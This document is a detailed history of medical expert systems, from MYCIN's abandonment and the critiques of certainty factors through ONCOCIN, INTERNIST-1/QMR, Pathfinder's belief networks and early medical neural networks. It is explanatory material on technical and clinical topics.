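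The team considered several remedies. The team could have connected MYCIN to the laboratory's computers, but it lacked the resources, and the research machine would still have been too slow and unreliable for a hospital. Buying MYCIN its own computer was unrealistic at 1970s prices. Moving it to a smaller machine would have meant rewriting it in another programming language, and the group had just seen how much work that took for part of DENDRAL, its earlier program for chemists.

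MYCIN's builders doubted that a computer could understand a doctor's description of a patient in ordinary language, and they expected its mistakes to annoy people. This was a major reason they chose backward chaining, which let the program ask narrow questions with answers of one or two words. But doctors then had to wait for the questions, which annoyed them. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher from France, wrote an addition called BAOBAB to let doctors describe the patient at the start, but it never worked well enough for the team to include in MYCIN.

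The project was also running out of staff and money. MYCIN still needed rules for other kinds of infection, but its two main medical experts at the time, Stanton Axline and Victor Yu, were leaving Stanford. Medical funding agencies wanted a finished product, and seemed to think that someone could write the missing rules by copying sentences from textbooks. Other agencies accepted that research was still necessary, but would not pay for both the medicine and the computer science. After three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, only the computer science received grants. The researchers had also lost some enthusiasm. They had found weaknesses in MYCIN's design and preferred to work on them in new programs. From late 1978 they kept MYCIN only for demonstrations and student projects.

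This account comes from the people who made the decision, and it rests on their forecast of how doctors would react. Nobody offered MYCIN to doctors on the wards, so the forecast was never tested. A team proud of its program's reasoning might also have preferred to blame terminals and typing. But the forecast is plausible, because doctors found the Leeds abdominal pain program too slow at five minutes per patient.

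### How quickly the knowledge aged

Within five years of the decision, MYCIN's advice was badly out of date. Drug companies had introduced third-generation cephalosporins, antibiotics that work against a wide range of bacteria and are less toxic than many older drugs. These drugs changed how doctors treated several common infections, but MYCIN, which had not been updated since 1978, could not recommend them.

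MYCIN's rules were technically easy to change because the knowledge base was separate from the rest of the program. But someone still had to decide what the new rules should be, test them on cases and check that they did not interfere with the old ones. By 1984 MYCIN's builders regarded this work as the critical bottleneck in making expert systems, and it soon became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. They had tried, largely without success, to rely less on programmers who interviewed experts and wrote the rules. They also had no tool for reconciling experts who thought about a problem in different terms. Their best solution was to put one person, whom they called a "czar", in charge of keeping the knowledge base consistent. A hospital that adopted MYCIN would have needed someone like that for as long as it used the program.

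### Liability and distrust

MYCIN's builders discussed the law mainly as a reason for programs to explain their advice. They argued that a doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding the alternatives may be legally negligent, so a program that gives only its conclusion is of little use to the doctor responsible for the treatment. They also cited professional pride, since doctors tend to believe they are right until someone gives them a reason to think otherwise. Shortliffe and Clancey listed legal liability among the practical barriers that medical expert systems still faced in 1984, along with the difficulty of connecting them to patient records and training people to use them, but neither this nor the builders' arguments show that fear of lawsuits stopped MYCIN.

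Some doctors disliked the whole idea. In 1980 the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that artificial intelligence struck him as "wrong in a deep sense, maybe even evil". He was objecting to a future network of machines that would do all of humanity's thinking, which is very different from a program that gives advice on antibiotics. Shortliffe and Buchanan replied that they were trying to build something closer to a textbook that could adapt its contents to one patient.

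### What 146 doctors said they wanted

Throughout the 1970s the team believed, on intuition, that explanations were crucial and that the lack of them largely explained why doctors had rejected the statistical programs. Testing this properly would have required a working program in a clinic, so the team settled for a questionnaire. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reported answers from 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had signed up for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 doctors, on Stanford's clinical faculty or in affiliated practices nearby, who received the questionnaire by post.

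The doctors rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for 12 of them.

| A consultation program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
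| improve the cost efficiency of tests and treatments | 0.85 |
| learn new information from medical experts | 0.84 |
| show common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| respond to voice commands instead of typing | 0.26 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | -0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | -0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | -0.80 |

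MYCIN only partly met the first demand and didn't meet the second at all. It also had trouble with common sense. The computer scientist John McCarthy once told it that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, came from a male patient, and MYCIN accepted this.

The low rating for "never make an incorrect diagnosis" meant that the doctors did not demand perfection, which they could not have demanded of a colleague either. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a program that performed as well as a human expert, provided it could explain itself and was easy to work with. The doctors did not have to choose between an accurate program without explanations and a less accurate one with them, so their answers cannot show how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation.

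In the questionnaire, the doctors also judged how likely such programs were to have various effects. On average, they leaned towards thinking that serious legal and ethical problems, or any threat to the physician's self-image, were unlikely. They were slightly more worried about government control, higher costs and patients blaming the computer for mistakes. This counts against the idea that liability dominated doctors' thinking, at least among those who replied.

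Of the 17 effects on the list, the doctors thought wasted time was the least likely, though MYCIN's builders had expected it to be one of the main reasons for rejecting the program. The doctors also gave "little effort to learn or use" a rating of only 0.35, well below explanations. But most of them had probably never used such a program, and it is easy to ask for explanations on a form. Working through fifty typed questions might have changed their priorities. The survey measured what doctors said they wanted, and nobody observed the same doctors using a program.

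The sample also leaned towards doctors who were sympathetic to medical computing. More than half had chosen to attend a course on the subject, and the rest worked at Stanford or had ties to it. Doctors in private practice, for whom researchers were designing many of the programs, were less optimistic about the effects of computers than academics were. Surgeons accepted an average of 4.4 of eight proposed uses of computers, compared with 6.0 for physicians in fields such as internal medicine and paediatrics. Teach and Shortliffe warn that they cannot generalise with certainty to the whole country, which is more convincing than their later statement that there is no reason to expect a national survey to come out very differently.

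Half of the people at the tutorial completed the questionnaire again afterwards. They knew more about computing than before, and their average rating for all the demands had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, which suggests that learning about the programs made these doctors expect more of them. They were no more willing to accept the proposed uses.

### Advice with and without explanations

One early experiment tested explanations more directly, using a program designed to advise doctors who were not psychiatrists on treating depression. The researchers asked both psychiatrists and other doctors to judge its recommendations, and compared their attitudes with and without explanations of the advice.

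Explanations made the non-psychiatrists more favourable to the recommendations. Among the psychiatrists, the effect depended on the content of each recommendation and explanation. The researchers thought the psychiatrists' results supported the view that explanations help doctors decide whether a computer's advice is reasonable.

That is a fair reading for the psychiatrists, who knew enough to recognise a poor argument. The results for the other doctors are harder to interpret. Explanations may have helped them see why good advice was good, or may have made the advice more persuasive simply because it came with reasons. The experiment measured attitudes, so it cannot show which of these happened or whether anyone treated patients better.

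### ONCOCIN, a program built around a form

In July 1979 the Stanford group began designing ONCOCIN, a program meant to avoid MYCIN's practical problems. It helped doctors give chemotherapy to patients enrolled in protocols, the detailed written plans that cancer researchers use to test treatments. Stanford's cancer clinic began using it in May 1981. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues describe it in *ONCOCIN* as a set of programs, one of which applied rules about chemotherapy in much the same spirit as MYCIN.

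The team chose the subject partly because the knowledge was easier to obtain. The protocol documents already set out much of what the program needed, and the clinic's cancer specialists were keen to help, though they had to add their own judgement about unusual situations the documents did not cover. To get a usable program quickly, the team left out inexact reasoning, so ONCOCIN had no equivalent of the certainty factors that MYCIN's builders had thought so much about. It also had no general method for reasoning about time.

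The designers spent far more effort on the clinic itself. They studied how information moved through it, consulted an engineer who specialised in human factors, and showed mock-ups to people with little experience of computers. A total of 29 people contributed to the design. Doctors in the clinic already recorded each visit on a paper form called a flow sheet, and ONCOCIN put a copy of that form on a screen. A consultation went like this:

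1. In the morning, the computer printed a summary for each patient due that day, with the diagnosis, the expected chemotherapy and any recent abnormal results.
2. After examining the patient, the doctor filled in the form on the screen, using a small keypad with its numbers arranged as on a push-button telephone.
3. While the doctor was still entering data, a second program applied the rules, so the recommended treatment was usually ready by the time the form was complete.
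4. The doctor accepted the recommendation or changed it. A short justification of each dose appeared when the doctor moved the cursor to it.
5. The computer printed a list of the tests to order and the date of the next visit.

All this took five to seven minutes at the terminal, and doctors could learn it in half an hour. It was no faster than the Leeds program, but it replaced time doctors already spent on the paper form. They could enter facts in any order and leave most of the form blank. The program required only two blood counts and any recent radiotherapy, which affect how much chemotherapy a patient can safely receive.

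Doctors still had complaints about ONCOCIN. They were annoyed when it interrupted them for facts that were not on the usual form, so the team moved those questions to a later part of the form and made them optional. The program also required doctors to justify even tiny changes to a dose, such as rounding it to the nearest pill size. The cancer specialists then defined a range for each drug within which a change did not matter, and the program stopped requiring reasons for those changes. At first it was available on only three mornings a week, so the records of patients who came at other times fell out of date. The team extended its hours to cover every visit by a patient on the system, and added a warning when the computer was likely to be slow, but doctors often carried on despite the warning.

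One of the most popular additions to ONCOCIN, a printed progress note, had little to do with expert reasoning. Doctors had to dictate this note after each visit, and some asked whether the program could write it. The team installed a small printer for this, and the program immediately became more attractive. The note also gave doctors a reason to enter complete data, because it was only as good as what they typed.

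The team formally studied how ONCOCIN affected doctors' attitudes, the completeness and accuracy of their records, and the quality of their treatment decisions. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives no results from these studies. Its evidence for the program's success is the team's experience in the clinic, where doctors used it with patients. MYCIN never reached this stage, but ONCOCIN's setting was unusually favourable. Some of the clinic's specialists had helped design the program, and a member of the team was on hand whenever it was running, to train doctors and keep the records current. The team considered this person's tact and competence particularly crucial.

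The experience with ONCOCIN also does not show how much explanations mattered to its users. The system combined them with quicker paperwork, printed notes and reminders of complicated protocols, and any of these could have persuaded a doctor to use it. The team describes no complaints or requests about the explanations. Perhaps the short on-screen justifications were good enough, or doctors seldom needed them for a treatment plan already written in a protocol.

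The group also tried a version in which the doctor entered a treatment plan first and the program commented only if the plan was clearly worse than its own. MYCIN's builders had come to regret making the computer the expert and the doctor the one asking for help, and this version avoided that.

By 1984 ONCOCIN was handling protocols for Hodgkin's disease, other lymphomas and breast cancer. The team was testing one for a type of lung cancer and planned to add the rest of Stanford's protocols. The clinic still did most of its work without the program. The team expected to change that within a few years by moving ONCOCIN to single-user computers, which other hospitals could then install.

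## From rules to probabilities, 1976 to 1995

Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani reported in *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (1992) that certainty factors were the most popular way to handle uncertainty in rule-based programs. They had tried rules for a program that diagnosed lymph node diseases, but had dropped them. By then, other leading groups in medical computing had also lost faith in large sets of rules. Some objections were mathematical, and others concerned the labour of building the programs and keeping them consistent. Most critics wanted better use of probability or of medical causes, and neural networks hardly figured in the debate.

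### The mathematical case against certainty factors

MYCIN's builders did not treat certainty factors as probabilities, but they used probabilities to define them. If evidence e supports a conclusion h, the factor is the share of the gap between the starting probability and certainty that the evidence closes. If the evidence counts against h, the factor is the share of the starting probability that it takes away, with a minus sign:

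factor = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)) for supporting evidence

factor = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / P(h) for opposing evidence

Adams showed in 1976 that much of MYCIN's scheme follows from ordinary probability, provided that findings are independent both among patients with the disease and in the whole population. This condition limits the numbers an expert can give. Suppose 1 patient in 11 has a disease, and a finding has a certainty factor of 0.7. The finding closes 70% of the gap between 1/11 and certainty, raising the probability to 8/11, or eight times its starting value. A second finding, with a factor of 0.4, would by itself raise the probability to 5/11, or five times its starting value. Under Adams's assumptions the two multipliers combine to 40, which gives an impossible probability of 40/11, or more than 360%. To keep the probability from exceeding 100%, the second factor would have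 to stay below about 0.04. MYCIN's experts chose their numbers one rule at a time, and nobody had told them about this limit.

Adams also found that certainty factors could rank diseases in the wrong order. If the evidence raises the probability of one disease from 80% to 90%, it closes half the gap to certainty, so the factor is 0.5. If it raises the probability of another from 20% to 80%, it closes three-quarters of the gap, so the factor is 0.75. The second disease scores higher despite being less likely, because the factor measures the change in belief, but MYCIN used it to rank diseases by how likely they were.

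Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, found a contradiction in the definition of certainty factors. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.4, and the doctor reports one finding with a factor of 0.7 and another with a factor of -0.5.

- If the supporting finding comes first, the probability rises to 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.82. The opposing finding then halves it to 0.41.
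- If the opposing finding comes first, the probability falls to 0.2. The supporting finding then raises it to 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.76.

The same two facts leave the hypothesis about as likely as before or make it nearly twice as likely, depending on which one the doctor types first.

In practice, MYCIN's formula for conflicting evidence did not match the definition, because it gives 0.4 for these two factors, 0.7 and -0.5, in either order. Heckerman kept the properties that MYCIN's builders had wanted and looked for a new definition to fit them. In one version, a certainty factor represents how much a finding multiplies the odds. A factor of 0.7 multiplies them by 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, and a factor of -0.5 multiplies them by 0.5. A starting probability of 0.4 means odds of 2 to 3, and the two findings together change these to 10 to 9, a probability of about 0.53, in either order.

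This repair made the scheme consistent, but it also showed that MYCIN's builders had reinvented a relative of Simple Bayes, the method they had set out to avoid. Their version needed even stronger assumptions, because findings had to be independent both among patients with the disease and among patients without it. When several diseases are possible, the patients without one disease are a mixture of people with the others, and findings in such a mixture tend to be correlated. Heckerman concluded that the assumptions seldom hold in real applications.

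Shortliffe and Buchanan defended certainty factors by pointing to MYCIN's performance, which matched that of experts. Adams accepted that the program had succeeded in spite of the theory, and thought this was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. The team's own experiment supports that explanation, since rounding the factors changed few of the treatments. But the defence applies only to problems like MYCIN's, where one drug can cover several possible organisms. A pathologist choosing between two similar tumours has no such margin for error, and Adams warned that the scheme could not do as well in many other fields.

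### Why large sets of rules became unmanageable

A rule in pure logic holds whatever else is true. If two lines are parallel, they never meet, and no further fact can change that. Heckerman and Horvitz (1987), in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, called this property modularity and argued that uncertain rules lack it. One of their examples uses three jars of jelly beans. The first holds one black bean and one white, the second two white, and the third two black. Someone hands you a jar at random, and you draw a bean, put it back and draw again.

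If your first bean is black, the chance that you have the mixed jar is still one in three. A rule that says "if black, then mixed jar" should therefore have a certainty factor of 0. But if you have already drawn a white bean, a black one proves that you have the mixed jar, so the same rule should have a factor of 1. No single number is right in both cases. The builder can write a separate rule for each combination of draws, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

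In an example from Heckerman and colleagues, a rule might treat peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, as evidence for appendicitis with a factor of 0.7. If the patient also has vaginal bleeding, this suggests a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, one that has developed outside the womb, which can cause peritonitis by itself. The bleeding therefore makes peritonitis more likely and appendicitis less likely, but when peritonitis becomes more likely, the rule can only make appendicitis more likely too.

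People who built large sets of rules met this problem in practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explained that anyone writing a set of rules must anticipate how each rule will interact with every other. A set of 500 rules, about the size of MYCIN's, contains nearly 125,000 pairs. As a program grew to cover more of medicine, new rules often interfered with old ones in ways that were unexpected and hard to repair. Schwartz and colleagues attributed this to the programs' lack of an overall diagnostic strategy to guide their reasoning. They also thought that rules captured what experts do but not why, which is close to what Clancey had found when he tried to teach students with MYCIN.

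Nearly all the successes of rule-based systems had come outside medicine. Companies used them to trace faults in telephone lines, plan maintenance at power stations and configure computers. These tasks were narrow, and a missed telephone fault is easier to tolerate than a missed diagnosis. In medicine, rules were used for a few limited jobs, such as interpreting breathing tests. Schwartz had predicted in 1970 that computers would have an entirely new role in medicine by 2000. Halfway to that date, Schwartz and colleagues wrote that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants. They hoped for more from programs that reasoned about the causes of disease, but admitted that these ran too slowly when they examined every case in depth.

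### INTERNIST-1 and its disease profiles

A group at the University of Pittsburgh tried to cover all of internal medicine without using MYCIN's kind of rules. Its medical expert was Jack Myers, a former head of the university's department of medicine, whom other doctors consulted about their hardest cases. Harry Pople, a computer scientist, had Myers reason aloud through dozens of published cases. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers compares the experience to psychoanalysis. Pople's first program reasoned in detail about anatomy and the causes of disease. It was very slow and often got stuck in loops, so the group replaced it with a simpler one, INTERNIST-1, which compared the patient with stored descriptions of diseases.

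*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) explains how the program worked. Each disease had a profile that listed its findings, with two numbers for each. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measured how strongly the finding suggested that disease over others. The frequency, from 1 to 5, measured how often patients with the disease had the finding. Each finding also had an import, from 1 to 5, which measured how important it was to explain that finding in any patient. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, fever had an evoking strength of 0 because so many diseases cause it, but a frequency of 4 because most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have it.

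The program turned these numbers into points:

| Value | Evoking strength: points gained for a finding the disease explains | Frequency: points lost for a listed finding the patient lacks | Import: points lost for a finding the disease does not explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 | 40 |

Suppose a patient has been drinking, has jaundice, a fever and a massively enlarged spleen, and is eating normally. Alcoholic hepatitis gains 10 points for the drinking, 4 for the jaundice and 1 for the fever. It loses 15 because most patients with the disease lose their appetite and this patient has not. It loses another 40 because its profile does not include a massively enlarged spleen, a finding with an import of 5. The total is -40, and another disease would probably rank higher.

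The program accepted the leading disease once its score was at least 90 points above that of its nearest competitor, regardless of the absolute scores. This margin was slightly more than the 80 points given for a conclusive finding. If the gap was smaller, the program asked more questions. It treated two diseases as competitors only if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Otherwise, the patient might have both. After accepting a diagnosis, the program set aside the findings it explained and began again with the rest. This allowed it to diagnose several diseases in one patient, which Simple Bayes could not do. However, it could never retract a conclusion.

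For their test, Miller and colleagues used difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1969, along with the diagnoses that pathologists later confirmed. They reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses, 43 in total, were all in the knowledge base. The table compares the program with the doctors who treated the patients at Massachusetts General Hospital and with the experts who discussed the cases for the journal.

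| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital doctors | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diseases named | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program performed almost as well as the hospital's doctors but much worse than the discussants. Leaving out 23 cases was reasonable in a test of the program's reasoning, but a doctor using it would have encountered those gaps in its knowledge. Its most common error, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. It once attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disorder caused by liver failure. Low potassium can contribute to that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. The disorder's profile listed causes and effects together without distinguishing them. Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1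 was not reliable enough for clinical use.

### What the knowledge cost

The Pittsburgh group's figures show the scale of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. By 1982 the group had spent 15 person-years on its knowledge base, which held over 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 findings. The group estimated that it still covered only 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Projects*, puts the total for building and maintaining the knowledge base at about 50 person-years.

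Myers had a photographic memory but insisted on basing the profiles on published research. A contributor, often a senior medical student, would read textbooks and then 50 to 250 journal articles about one disease. The reading alone usually took two to four weeks of full-time work. The profile included only findings that at least two separate groups had reported, and the contributor then took any gaps or contradictions to specialists. Myers points out that omissions did harm, because a finding missing from a profile counted against the disease whenever a patient had it.

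This knowledge at least went out of date slowly. Miller estimates that only 1 to 3% of the known findings of a typical disease change each year, while knowledge of the best treatments has a half-life of a few years. That difference helps explain why MYCIN, which chose drugs, became outdated so fast.

The group had hoped to correct INTERNIST-1's faults with a successor that represented causes, severity and the course of a disease over time. Myers, who had already spent a decade on the existing knowledge base, gave up on this plan in the mid-1980s, remarking that there was no "person-century" left to build the new one. Pople continued with the more ambitious design, while Myers and Randolph Miller moved the old profiles to desktop computers as Quick Medical Reference (QMR).

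### Pathfinder and the return to probability

Researchers used Pathfinder, the lymph-node program, to compare ways of combining evidence while keeping the medical knowledge the same. David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and Larry Fagan of Stanford began it in 1983 with Bharat Nathwani, a pathologist at the University of Southern California. They wanted to help general pathologists distinguish more than 60 diseases by what they saw under the microscope. In one study of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases, experts had to change as many as 65% of general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases.

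The first version applied logical rules in a fixed order and annoyed Nathwani with questions that had no bearing on the diseases still under consideration. The next version combined evidence with a simplified form of Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability in which each finding lends some support to a disease. Nathwani was satisfied with it. The team then switched the program to Simple Bayes without telling him, and after a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

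Some years later the team ran a formal test, which Heckerman describes in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*. A trainee pathologist examined slides from 26 of Nathwani's old cases and recorded the features. The comparison used 24 of these cases, because the team dropped two that were confusing. Three methods turned the features into probabilities, or similar scores, for each disease. Nathwani rated each result from 0 to 10, with the methods in random order. The team also asked Nathwani how bad each possible misdiagnosis would be for a patient, so they could express the harm from errors as an added risk of death.

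| Method | Nathwani's average mark | Cases in which it chose the best diagnosis | Average harm, as added risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 | 831 in a million |
| Odds method, closely related to certainty factors | 7.33 | 17 | 831 in a million |
| Simplified Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 in a million |

The "best" diagnosis was the one that followed from Nathwani's own probabilities and values. The Dempster–Shafer version probably did badly because it ignored evidence against a disease. Even when a feature ruled out a disease, the method left that disease's score unchanged.

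Several researchers had argued at conferences that the choice of method makes little difference in a large, realistic system. The poor result for Dempster–Shafer refutes that as a general claim. But Simple Bayes and the method related to certainty factors were much closer than later criticism suggests. Nathwani preferred Simple Bayes, though the statistical evidence for that preference was fairly weak, and the two methods did the same average harm. Nathwani, who judged the methods, had also supplied the program's probabilities, so the marks measure agreement with Nathwani and do not directly show which method was right about the patients.

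Simple Bayes still counted related findings twice. To correct this, the team rebuilt Pathfinder as a belief network, a graph of diseases and findings whose links carry probabilities. Szolovits and Pauker credit the analysis behind such networks to Judea Pearl and to Greg Cooper, who had earlier helped to test MYCIN with rounded certainty factors. Most diseases and findings directly influence only a few others, so the builder can leave out most of the possible links. The program needs probabilities only for the remaining links, and it uses the laws of probability to update the probabilities across the network when a new finding arrives.

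A belief network can handle the patient with peritonitis. Suppose, for simplicity, that 10% of some group of patients have appendicitis, that 1% independently have a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, and that either condition always causes peritonitis and nothing else does. About 10.9% then have peritonitis, so a patient who has it has appendicitis with a probability of 10 / 10.9, or 92%. If a scan then confirms an ectopic pregnancy, that explains the peritonitis, and the probability of appendicitis falls back to 10%. This requires no special rule, because the network links both causes to the same finding.

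Experts also found a belief network's numbers easier to supply. A rule needs a number for how strongly a finding suggests a disease, but doctors are usually more comfortable judging how often a disease produces a finding. That figure is also more stable, since it doesn't depend on how common the other diseases are. Shortliffe, who had created certainty factors, came to see their limits, and in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* he and Heckerman call belief networks a promising way to build practical expert systems.

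The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck remained. The new Pathfinder contained more than 14,000 probabilities, and experts had to estimate most of them because nobody had the data to calculate them. The Leeds group had found that doctors' estimates worked less well than figures from real patients. Even so, Heckerman and colleagues report that the new version was at least as accurate as Nathwani in a formal evaluation.

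The American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling a version of Pathfinder called Intellipath in 1988, and by 1992 about 200 pathologists used it. It ranked the possible diseases, suggested which feature to check next and drew a bar chart of how each answer would shift the balance between the two leading diseases. The team did not let Pathfinder choose a diagnosis, because the best choice depended on how the patient felt about the risks of each mistake. A pathologist still had to recognise the features under the microscope and enter them, so Intellipath came with a videodisc of example images to help.

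### Turning QMR into a belief network

Another group tried to do the same for all of internal medicine. Its network, QMR-DT, had 534 diseases on one level, 4,040 findings on the level below and 40,740 links between them, according to *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model*. *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* explains that the group could reuse the old frequency numbers because Randolph Miller supplied a table for converting them into probabilities. But the Pittsburgh profiles did not record how common each disease was, so the group had to add those figures, as *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* notes.

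A finding such as fever has many possible causes, and a patient may have several of them at once. Ten linked diseases can occur in 1,024 combinations, each with its own probability of fever. QMR-DT avoided specifying all of these by using the noisy-OR, a shortcut described in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*. It assumes that each disease a patient has can cause the finding independently, as can causes outside the network, so ten diseases need only 11 probabilities. If one disease causes fever in 80% of patients, another in 50%, and outside causes in 10%, a patient with both diseases has a 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09 probability of not having a fever, and so a 91% probability of having one.

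The network still made assumptions that doctors would question. It treated diseases as unrelated, although one often leads to another, and it recorded each finding only as present or absent. Better mathematics had made the reasoning consistent, but exact calculation was still difficult. In principle a patient could have any combination of the 534 diseases, and the number of combinations has 161 digits. Much of the research on QMR-DT therefore went into approximations.

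### The 1994 comparison and the "Greek Oracle"

By the early 1990s doctors could buy several diagnostic programs. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested QMR, Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases of real patients. The researchers entered the facts of each case into each program, using that program's own vocabulary, and the program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

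No program was best on every measure. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%, depending on the program and the set of cases. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on a program's list were relevant, and the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable. But each program also added about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered but found relevant when they saw them. The journal's editorial, Kassirer's *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (1994), gave the programs a C.

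Berner and colleagues concluded that these programs suited doctors who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest. The programs are therefore most useful as reminders for people who already know a good deal of medicine. But the study tested the programs' lists, so it does not show how often a doctor using a program would have reached a better diagnosis or been misled by a poor suggestion.

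Two of QMR's developers, Miller and Masarie, had already argued that the early programs gave the doctor the wrong role. *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990) criticised programs that had the doctor enter the facts of a case and then wait for an answer. They believed this ambitious model had contributed to the poor acceptance of diagnostic programs, and described how their views had changed between INTERNIST-1 and QMR. In QMR, a doctor could look up a disease as in a textbook, explore which diseases might explain a combination of findings, or ask for a full consultation.

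Their argument comes from long experience with one project rather than an experiment, but it fits what happened elsewhere. Pathfinder left the final diagnosis to others, and one version of ONCOCIN only commented on the doctor's own plan. Both gave the doctor more to do than answer questions, and neither had to produce a complete diagnosis.

### Rules as alerts

Hospital software still uses rules, but for much smaller jobs than MYCIN's. A typical rule might trigger a warning when a doctor orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy to it. Others check a dose against the patient's kidney function, flag drug interactions, or remind the doctor that a guideline calls for a test.

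These tasks avoid most of the problems that made the larger systems fail. The rules seldom form chains, and many have conditions that are simply true or false, so one rule rarely interferes with another. Schwartz and colleagues observed that a program can check a doctor's plan far more easily than it can create one. Checking also fits the way doctors work. Szolovits and Pauker argued that advice must arrive while the doctor is choosing a treatment and writing the order, without extra typing. They thought the greatest obstacle to decision support was the lack of patient records that programs could read. A few hospital systems, such as HELP, already combined records with advice, and such rules could spread as more hospitals put their records on computers.

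Small rules created a new problem called alert fatigue. Doctors who see many warnings of little value stop paying attention to them. They can override many of these warnings and go ahead with the order.

A doctor may be right to override a warning, since the patient may already have taken the drug safely. But a doctor who dismisses most warnings with good reason may also dismiss one that matters. Opacity is an unlikely cause of alert fatigue, because the whole reason for an allergy warning can fit in a line or two. Doctors can understand such a rule and still find it useless for a particular patient.

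## The first medical neural networks, 1988 to 2010

Neural networks reached medicine in the late 1980s, after most builders of large rule-based programs had lost faith in those programs. The networks revived the approach of the older Leeds abdominal pain program, which used cases with known diagnoses to calculate how much weight to give each finding. Dybowski reports in *Neural Computation in Medicine* that the medical database Medline held 2 articles on neural networks from 1990 and 473 from 1998. Few of these networks were ever used to advise doctors about patients. The first to be widely used was part of a product that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and two large American studies found that the product did not make radiologists more accurate.

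### How a network learns

A network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Take a single unit that estimates the probability of meningitis from two findings, fever and a stiff neck. An input is 1 if the patient has the finding and 0 if not. Suppose the weights are 1.2 for fever and 2.0 for a stiff neck, and the bias is -2.5. For a patient with both findings:

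total = 1.2 × 1 + 2.0 × 1 − 2.5 = 0.7

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−0.7) ≈ 0.67

If the records show that this patient had meningitis, the right answer was 1 and the unit's output was 0.33 too low. A common training rule changes each weight by the error times the input times a learning rate that the programmer chooses. With a rate of 0.5, both weights and the bias rise by 0.5 × 0.33 × 1, or about 0.17. The patient's total becomes 1.2 and the probability rises to about 0.77. If the patient had been healthy, the same rule would have lowered the probability to about 0.42. The weight of a finding the patient lacks does not change, because its input is 0. The computer repeats this for every patient in the training data, usually many times.

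A single unit like this is the same model as logistic regression, a standard statistical method that medical researchers already used, and its weights are easy to interpret. A weight of 1.2 for fever means that fever multiplies the odds of meningitis by e^1.2, or about 3.3, whatever the patient's other findings. Unlike Simple Bayes, logistic regression fits all the weights together, so it is less likely to count the same evidence twice when two findings usually occur together.

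In pneumonia, both a very high and a very low temperature are bad signs, but a single unit that takes temperature as a number can only make the predicted risk rise steadily or fall steadily as temperature increases. A hidden layer, a row of units between the inputs and the output, removes this limit. One hidden unit can respond to temperatures above 39°C and another to temperatures below 35°C, and the output unit can raise the predicted risk in both cases. Hidden units can also respond to combinations, such as a finding that matters only in old people. Dybowski and Gant, in *Clinical Applications of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe each hidden unit as forming a flat boundary through the space of possible patients and the output unit as blending these boundaries into regions.

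The records contain the correct output but not the correct values for the hidden units. Backpropagation, which became popular after a 1986 paper, deals with this by working backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each earlier weight contributed to it. The computer then adjusts all the weights at once.

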